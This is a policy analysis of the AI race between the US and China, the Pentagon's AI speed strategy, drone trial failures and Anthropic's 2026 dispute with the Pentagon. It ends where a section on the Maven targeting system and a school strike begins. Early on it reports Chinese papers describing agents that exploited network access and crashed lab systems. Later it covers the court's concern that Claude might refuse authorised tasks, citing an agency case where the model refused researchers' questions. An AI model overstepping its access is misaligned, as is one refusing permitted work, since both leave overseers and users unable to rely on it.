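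*If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, by Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviews technical papers from Chinese laboratories. The papers describe agents exploiting network access that their test environments already allowed and sometimes crashing the laboratories' own systems, but none reports an attack on an outsider. A worse incident might stay secret, because Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law doesn't guarantee publication either.

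American cloud providers are also responsible for some of the missing checks. Just Security reports that Microsoft is the only major cloud provider to have publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, R1. Microsoft now warns in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, and it leaves that job to customers. A business that assumes its cloud provider has tested a Chinese model may therefore be using one that nobody in the supply chain has examined.

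### Chinese military use

China's military is interested in these models. Procurement notices from the People's Liberation Army have named DeepSeek, and in February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a self-driving military vehicle that uses DeepSeek's technology. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, counts at least seven Chinese developers with powerful systems and argues that the Communist Party erases the boundary between the military and private companies.

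A company's role in military work is often disputed. The US Commerce Department has restricted exports to Z.ai on national-security grounds, but the Future of Life Institute notes that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud deny American allegations of military ties. Since most Chinese models are open-weight, the armed forces can also use them without the developers' help or knowledge.

Outsiders know very little about how the Chinese military tests language models before using them. Its adoption of DeepSeek shows that it wants the technology, but not whether it skipped testing.

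### The American turn in 2025

The second prediction concerns the leader. American policy did turn against AI regulation in 2025, but the first step can't have been a response to R1's success. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released the model and a week before the market fell. Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety-test results. The Republican Party had promised in 2024 to repeal it, complaining that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, so Trump would almost certainly have revoked it even without DeepSeek.

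Trump signed a replacement order three days later. It called for an action plan within 180 days, so the plan published in July had been commissioned before the market fell. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites the order as an example of officials treating safeguards as a threat to "American technological leadership".

On 11 February Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also warned, evidently referring to China, that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military and surveillance purposes. But he spent much of the speech complaining about European regulation, as American companies had done for years. In 2023 Altman had said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the rules. Vance would probably have objected to the rules even without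 R1, though R1 gave his warning more force.

In March 2025 OpenAI, responding to a government request for ideas for the action plan, described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the race to China, and they also wanted to spare companies from following different rules in different states. This was the clearest American attempt in 2025 to remove checks on AI in the name of competition with China, but Congress did not enact the ban.

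The action plan, *Winning the Race*, made rivalry its explicit theme. It directed agencies to look for regulations that hold AI back. But it also called for research into making AI more controllable and, according to CAISI, directed the centre to look for security weaknesses in foreign models. That last instruction added a check on those models, and it is the part of the plan least likely to have existed without China.

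By 2026 Washington was also trying to slow China's developers, which trailed America's. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused it of distilling American models on a large scale, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were possible, Lawfare reported. In the 2013 model, the leader can protect a shrinking lead only by taking fewer precautions, but a government can instead obstruct its rival. It can also restrain its own companies. In June, within days of Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security.

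The best evidence for the second prediction comes from companies. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits, and that some had made their restraint depend on what competitors do. But these companies also compete with one another, and Thorbecke thinks American developers put more pressure on one another than China does.

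### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks the policy is self-defeating. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. If each country acts on this belief, all of them become more exposed to accidents and attacks, a result he calls mutually assured deregulation. He argues that the policy makes sense only if deregulation gives a country a lasting lead, safety rules slow innovation substantially, and being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

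He argues against the first by citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. That figure exaggerates the change, because the lag measured in months has shrunk less. His argument still holds with a lead of six to eight months, which is too short to keep a dangerous capability from a rival for long. But his opponents worry about the same short lead, because a three-month delay would use up about half of it.

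On the second assumption, Abiri admits that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, but AI may differ. China is a more relevant case. Its developers have stayed within months of the frontier with fewer chips and under a compulsory registration system, so binding rules evidently don't rule out rapid progress.

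Abiri answers the third assumption separately for each kind of threat. In the short run, he expects weak oversight to help people who spread misinformation or break into computers, later to help those who want biological weapons, and eventually to lead to AI that nobody can control. Deregulation would leave a country exposed to each of these threats even if it had the best models. His claim that deregulation is mutual is less convincing, because Beijing has made concessions to industry but has kept its registration system and added new rules while Washington was removing some.

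Others see falling behind as the greater danger. CNAS argues that the Chinese Communist Party treats AI as a tool of political control and great-power competition. American caution could make everyone less safe if it allowed models with weaker safeguards to become the world's standard. This fear has some basis, since downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025, according to CAISI.

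Yet fear of China need not lead to weaker tests at home. The Just Security article, whose author has also written for CNAS about the threat from Chinese AI, recommends a common testing standard for American and foreign models and about $60 million a year for CAISI. It argues that the United States should preserve its lead by tightening chip controls and restricting China's access to American models.

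The disagreement is then about how long the checks take. CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, and the British and American testers published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 after seven days. A week's delay would use up very little of a six-month lead. Thorough testing for rare and catastrophic failures would take longer, and if it took several months, the United States would have to give up much of its lead or persuade China to wait as well.

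## The Pentagon's policy of speed, 2023–2026

The Pentagon has twice set itself deadlines that leave little time for thorough testing. In August 2023 it promised to field thousands of autonomous systems, mostly drones, within two years. In January 2026 it told its staff to get new frontier models to the armed forces within 30 days of release. Its leaders justified both policies by pointing to foreign rivals, so these policies are a good place to look for checks cut because of competition.

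### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the drone programme, called Replicator, on 28 August 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), she said it would help offset China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and forces. The Pentagon wanted "attritable" systems, cheap enough that commanders could accept losing many of them. It chose systems including the Switchblade 600, a munition that circles over an area before it strikes, and the Altius-600 and Ghost-X drones made by Anduril, a young American defence company.

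By the deadline, the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands. T. S. Allen, who ran the first phase until the summer of 2025, said there were "thousands more on contract" when he left, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). The exact number delivered is classified. The Washington Times (2025) reported that supporters say the programme's more important achievement was changing how the Pentagon buys modern weapons. The Pentagon has since moved Replicator to a new group within Special Operations Command.

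The Pentagon set Replicator's schedule because of China, but it missed its target, which suggests that officials did not remove every obstacle to meeting it. In October 2023 Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told a House committee that the Pentagon's buying system could meet such timelines only in very limited circumstances and "outside the normal rules". If the Pentagon had abandoned those rules, it would probably have delivered more drones. Outsiders can't check this properly, because some members of Congress have struggled to get even basic information about the programme.

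### Failures in the 2025 trials

In July 2025 a drone boat stalled during a naval trial off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. The boats came from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention.

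Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on software failures and human error. The accidents happened partly because the boats' onboard systems failed to communicate with external autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

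Anduril's drones also had problems. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises press reports that more than a dozen drone boats using the company's Lattice software stopped in May 2025 because they had not executed their commands. Altius drones crashed twice in Air Force tests that November. The Defense Post reported that a Ghost X drone crashed during an Army exercise in Germany and that Anduril attributed the crash to a rotor problem.

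Anduril spokesperson Shannon Prior told Reuters that these were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that failures are "a natural – and intentional" part of testing. In a blog post quoted by DroneXL (2025), the company called such failures, and the lessons they bring, "essential and unavoidable". The Pentagon described its drone trials as part of a "competitive and iterative approach".

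The makers are right that a failed test is not a deployment error. Soyuz 1 shows what can happen when engineers skip the test that would have failed, and the paused L3Harris contract suggests that someone at the Pentagon acted on the test results. But this defence depends on testing before buying. BlackSea was already building dozens of boats a month, and the Navy had committed at least $160 million to the company, so any fault the trials reveal may already be in boats the Navy has bought. Anduril said its Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours but gave no success rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the crashes were isolated.

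### The strategy memo of January 2026

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, went much further on 9 January 2026 with a six-page memo setting out his AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). Its theme is that military AI is a race and "speed wins". His department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

Hegseth ordered work on seven "Pace-Setting Projects":

| Project | Purpose |
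|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technologists find, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations keep American forces ahead of enemies that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence about enemies leads to new weapons "in hours not years" |
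| Project Grant | Deterrence moves from fixed positions to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Three million military and civilian staff get access to leading AI models |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take on office work |

Each project has one leader, who reports progress monthly and had six months to arrange a first demonstration with the system's intended users. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the Pentagon's AI policy, tracks a wider group of AI projects and ranks them by "speed and impact". Hegseth also ordered measures of how quickly projects deploy, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions, but not of how often they make mistakes.

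The memo also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, test and evaluation, contracting and several other activities. He seems to count testing rules among the obstacles, since the same sentence mentions "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The literal wording could also mean removing whatever holds testing up, such as a shortage of test ranges, which would make systems safer.

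His speech announcing the strategy at SpaceX's headquarters supports that reading. He said the department now treated barriers in areas including test and evaluation as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", and added, "we are blowing up these barriers", according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. An operational risk is something that could make a mission fail, so the phrase puts slow testing in the same category as the faults testing is meant to find.

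### Thirty days and "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth wrote that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old". He told the Chief Digital and AI Office to agree on a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a main criterion for future purchases. His memo requires the ability to deploy within 30 days but doesn't order staff to deploy every new model. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 made the 30-day timeline mandatory.

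A month is enough for some useful testing, as the seven-day assessment of Kimi K3 showed. The Pentagon could also start earlier if a supplier gave it a model before release. But a month leaves little time to find rare failures or train the people who will rely on the model, and errors in some kinds of work take longer than that to discover.

In the memo's best-known sentence, Hegseth told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system pursues the goals people intend. In that sense of the word, he was telling the armed forces to use systems that might not do what they were supposed to.

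The word may have had a less alarming meaning. The memo doesn't define it, but Hegseth repeated the thought in his speech just after complaining about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). He may have meant that offices should act before they all agree. But some of those offices exist to check whether systems work, so either meaning favours going ahead with less checking.

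This is the clearest statement by a government that a race is its reason for accepting more risk from AI. The memo never mentions China. It refers to "our adversaries", claims the United States already leads them, and attributes the race partly to the pace of America's own private sector. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead, but Hegseth asked for speed without estimating the U.S. lead.

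### Which checks remain

The board can't waive an act of Congress. Federal law requires the Pentagon to test a major weapon under realistic operational conditions before buying it in full quantities. Courtney, a naval officer, notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 sets its own binding requirements alongside the memo. The law of war also applies however quickly a system enters service. But a cheap drone or a chatbot subscription is not usually a major weapons programme, so the testing law may not cover the products the Pentagon now buys fastest.

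The main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose first version Scharre helped to write. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also calls for realistic testing and, for some autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. The directive remains in place, but it is a policy the Pentagon wrote, not a statute, so the Pentagon can change it and the board could apparently waive parts of it. Because it governs weapons, it offers less protection when software only recommends a target and a person decides whether to fire.

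Other rules concerned "responsible AI". The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, set out six broad tenets in 2021 and published a plan to carry them out in 2022. The tenets include calls for oversight, verification and monitoring. In his speech, Hegseth redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" systems, used securely and within the law. The memo rejects "Utopian Idealism", directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring existing AI guidance into line, and requires contracts to permit "any lawful use", a demand that soon led to a dispute with Anthropic.

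Hegseth complained mainly about diversity policies and suppliers' restrictions, not about reliability. An AI model that refuses a lawful order or gives a politically slanted answer can also fail soldiers. But his new definition doesn't mention monitoring systems in use, which is how an organisation discovers faults its tests missed.

### Missed demonstrations and an understaffed office

The first demonstrations of the seven projects were due in July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. As with Replicator, the delay may mean that people refused to rush unfinished systems, or that the work was harder than expected. Kane and Chaudhry added that the department had cleared eight companies to supply its classified networks but had not increased the staff and facilities that evaluate AI models to match.

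Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that GenAI.mil, one part of the new policy, grew from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. He suggested that AI could draft a yearly report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Congress relies on such reports to oversee the department, so an invented fact in one could hide a problem elsewhere in the department.

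In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its review of responsible AI at the Pentagon. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the division responsible for this work was set up to speed adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring. In February 2026 only three of the division's ten authorised posts had staff, and officials didn't expect to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

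The reorganisation also weakened the office's independence by placing the people who are supposed to promote testing under the official in charge of waiving requirements. Since August 2025 the Chief Digital and AI Office, which contains the responsible-AI division, has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board.

GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the responsible-AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system. A team that looks for risks ought to find some, so the four teams that had found none may deserve more attention.

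The strategy can't have caused those answers. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that GAO ran its survey between June and August 2025, months before Hegseth signed the memo. GAO also warned that the ten projects it examined can't represent the whole department, which had reported at least 378. The council meant to coordinate responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, and did not meet again until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. The lapse looks more like ordinary neglect than a decision to reduce oversight to compete with China.

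The staffing figures are harder to excuse, because they date from after the memo. The Pentagon was accelerating its use of AI while leaving most jobs in this small division unfilled. It accepted GAO's recommendations to address the shortage and give the council a formal charter. It had carried out neither by 22 October, but the report had appeared only eight days earlier.

### The case for speed

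A delay can lead to deaths, even though nobody investigates it as an accident. If better software would help soldiers detect an incoming drone, every month of testing leaves them with the worse system. The Pentagon has often taken far longer than it needed to, and not all of the 25 years that the F-35 took were spent making it safer. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, agree that the barriers it removed were "long overdue for removal". To be worth using, a new system has to do better than the people or machines it would replace, but it doesn't have to be perfect.

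This argument, often called the risk of inaction, is sound but incomplete. Testing is worth the wait only if it is likely to prevent more harm than the delay causes, and that depends on the system. A month's delay may do great harm if the system protects a base from drones, but little if it is an office assistant. With software that helps choose targets, either a delay or a mistake can kill people. Hegseth decided the matter in advance for all systems, and urged officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The comparison was at least partly a way to make delay look more harmful than it was at the time.

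Supporters of speed also believe it can make systems more reliable. Hegseth wanted to give AI to operators, collect their feedback "within days not years" and update the software faster than an enemy could adapt. Engineers can't foresee every condition a system will meet, so they may learn more from giving the right users an early version than from another year in a laboratory. If quick feedback improves reliability, speed does not always reduce safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues assume.

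Kane and Chaudhry think that hurried evaluation will defeat its own purpose, because operators will stop trusting a model if nobody has identified where it fails. They also fear automation bias, in which operators trust a model too much, because a language model can present a wrong answer fluently and with precise coordinates. They cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025 and did not test military work, so it is weak evidence of how current systems perform in the field. The wide range still shows why a unit needs to test a model on its own tasks.

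Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that the armed forces should regard responsible AI as "the same as operationally effective AI", because both require people to know what a system can't do. The Pentagon took the same position in its 2022 plan. On this view, a shortage of testers slows deployment.

### What the drone war in Ukraine suggests

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the best available test of the claim about feedback. Ukraine said it had sent a million drones to the front in 2024, 96 per cent of them made in Ukraine. Crews often see a failure at once, when the drone's video cuts out, and can report it within days to a manufacturer in the same country. The manufacturer can then change a part or some code and send the crew a new version.

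Much of this competition is about electronic jamming, which cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot or blocks satellite navigation. Both sides have responded with software that keeps a drone on a chosen target after it loses its link, and with drones controlled through a thin trailing optical fibre, which radio jamming can't block. Each side then looks for ways to counter the other's designs, so a design that works one month may fail a few months later. If approval takes too long, a drone could be ineffective by the time it is deployed, however thoroughly it was tested.

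Anduril's experience supports the case for feedback from the field. Its Ghost drone struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine, and the company released the Ghost X in late 2023 to fix the problem. A peacetime test might have revealed this weakness, but only if the testers had reproduced Russian jamming accurately. The later rotor failure in Germany shows the limit of field feedback, since fixing a reported fault doesn't reveal the next one.

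Ukraine's experience also supports the case for speed more than the case for autonomy. According to Reuters, the sea drones that neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet are primarily remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each. The US Navy wants swarms that operate without human command, at up to a few million dollars per boat. Ukraine's designers learned quickly while keeping a human operator who could notice problems. The Americans had boats collide while trying to learn quickly and remove the operator.

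Feedback from the front also reveals failed attacks much better than mistaken targets. A crew knows when its drone has crashed or missed, but it may not know that the man it killed was a farmer, because the attack looks like a success on the screen. Someone would have to investigate on the ground, often in enemy-held territory, and the manufacturer and crew may not want to hear the result. Designers who rely on crews' reports will therefore make drones more accurate without necessarily improving the choice of targets.

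Ukraine accepts unreliable drones because its soldiers are dying while they wait for better ones. Rivalry with China did not put the Pentagon in that position in January 2026. The rivalry also did not provide daily reports from a front line, so the Pentagon had to get its feedback from exercises and trials like those off California. The Ukrainian example is therefore a good reason to run such tests sooner and more often, and to let soldiers take part, but not to let a board waive them.

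## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, 2026

Anthropic refused to accept the "any lawful use" term from Hegseth's strategy memo without two exceptions, and the Pentagon responded by barring the company from defence work. Unlike the Google employees who protested in 2018, Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the armed forces. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote of "the existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies" and pointed out that his company had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

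### What Anthropic refused, and why

The most detailed public account of the negotiations is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued after Anthropic sued. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

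In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". This demand came before Hegseth's memo. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, given how serious a mistake could be. He said Anthropic based its limits on what it knew about its models' failures and was not questioning the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

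Anthropic objected to mass surveillance mainly on principle. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. It also had a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company said that giving up its limits would also contradict its founding values.

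Engineers could eventually answer the objection about weapons by building a more reliable model. But a more capable model would also make mass surveillance more effective, which would strengthen the principled objection to it.

Both limits were narrow. They did not stop the armed forces from using Claude to help select targets in the war with Iran, and Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. The limits also existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do or switch the model off once it was installed, so it had to trust the Pentagon to keep to the terms.

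### The Pentagon's argument

In the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin summarised the Pentagon's position that the department, not a private company, must decide which functions its AI tools can safely perform. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

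This position has considerable merit. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not the head of Anthropic. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when they need it. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If his account is accurate, the arrangement could have been unworkable in a fast-moving battle. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

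Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a tool that missions depend on.

But the argument doesn't fully support the Pentagon's position. Amodei agreed that the department makes military decisions, but that doesn't oblige a company to sell its product for every lawful purpose, and Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Winning an election also doesn't establish whether a model can distinguish a soldier from a civilian. The Pentagon could have answered that it tests each new Claude model before approving it, but Lin noted that the record the Pentagon compiled to justify its sanctions did not discuss those tests.

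The Pentagon also said the restrictions were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. If so, accepting them would have changed little, which suggests it objected mostly to a supplier influencing how it used the technology. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons.

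### The threats and the sanctions

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as indispensable and invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

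Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company working with the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic. Both men accused Anthropic of trying to strong-arm the Pentagon. Neither mentioned China or any other foreign competitor.

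The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only Claude's direct use in Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. More than 100 business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the sanctions. Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the damage as severe, told the court that if the measures stood in full, it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026.

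Even so, the government kept dealing with Anthropic. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract with the comment, "I think we are very close here." In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

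### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin suspended the sanctions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the second law while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war. Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June. The appeals court upheld it in September by two votes to one.

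Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how both rulings can stand.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk under the law in question | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the court thought the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
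| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Practical effect | A permanent injunction blocks the wider sanctions | The Pentagon may remove Claude and stop contractors using it in Pentagon work |

The appeals court's majority said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court did not accuse Anthropic of bad intentions. The judges reasoned that a company that trains its model to refuse some tasks might also train it to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law required malicious intent too.

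On this view, a refusal by Claude is itself a reliability problem. The concern is fair, because a model that stops cooperating during an operation could get soldiers killed, but there was little evidence for it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted in the order that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

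The court also cited Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would break its terms. Lin describes what may be the same episode, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a software supplier. Before the sanctions, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive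 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the court to grant a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Rival laboratories

Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies supported Anthropic in California, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief for it in Washington. The California group argued that the sanctions would "chill open deliberation" among the people best placed to understand how AI could be catastrophically misused. They were defending the freedom to argue about military uses, and would not necessarily all have refused the same ones.

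Their employers went on selling to the Pentagon. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Canadian Lawyer, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's demands. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said in July that its contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", which is a longer list than Anthropic's. Google's agreement restricts the two uses on Anthropic's list, subject to its clause about "appropriate" human oversight.

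It is puzzling that the Pentagon would accept from OpenAI the limits it punished Anthropic for. Perhaps OpenAI's clauses only repeat existing law and leave the Pentagon to interpret it. Amodei took a similar view in a leaked memo to his staff, calling the agreed protections "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor on the day it won Pentagon business. Or the Pentagon may have minded Anthropic's public criticism more than its limits, as Lin concluded. Both explanations could be true, and the published descriptions of the contracts don't show how much each contributed.

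### What the refusal changed

The clearest result of the dispute was that the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Kane and Chaudhry report that it had one approved supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks before the agreements of 1 May, and eight afterwards. Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the armed forces of frontier AI, and it may have made mistakes more likely, since the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate models did not keep pace with the number of suppliers.

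The Pentagon still gave itself until 30 September, seven months after Trump's order, to end all work involving Anthropic. A military evidently can't replace a model quickly once its staff and contractors have built it into their systems. That difficulty gives a developer some bargaining power, but it isn't evidence that the refusal delayed any autonomous weapon.

The contracts provide better evidence that refusal can reduce risk. OpenAI and Google say, in different words, that their agreements restrict the two uses Anthropic refused. The dispute may have made those restrictions the minimum that a supplier could defend to its staff and the public. But the companies might have asked for them anyway. OpenAI claimed some protections on the day the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, and hundreds of Google employees were campaigning against classified work before Google signed.

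Any effect on the law has so far been mixed. OpenAI now supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, but its support has no legal force. Unless the full court reverses the September ruling, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier for restrictions the supplier imposes openly and in good faith, which makes refusal riskier for the next company. Lin's ruling offers suppliers some protection by holding that the government can't punish them for criticising it.

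Anthropic's refusal probably moved more work to other suppliers than it prevented. Competition made that easier, but the competitors were other American companies, and a Chinese developer could not have taken Anthropic's place on the Pentagon's networks. The Pentagon was also fighting a war when it began replacing Claude. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that rivalry with China overrode a safety judgment.

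When Google's staff made the company give up a Pentagon contract in 2018, Google lost little else. Anthropic's own leaders asked for much less in 2026, yet the government tried to ban the company from all federal work. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers in both cases.

While contracts and uses remain secret, outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI's and Google's exclusions bind the Pentagon, or who decides whether human oversight is "appropriate". They also cannot know whether the armed forces have already used a model for an excluded purpose, or whether Claude's replacements make more mistakes than Claude did. The suppliers may not know either, since Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, but suppliers can report only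 the incidents they know about.

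## The Maven targeting system and the Minab school strike, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American planners used Claude, as part of the Maven Smart System, to prepare the strikes. One of the first strikes hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American records still listed the school as a naval facility. Officials, former officers and Palantir disagree about how much AI contributed to the mistake.

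### How a target reaches a missile

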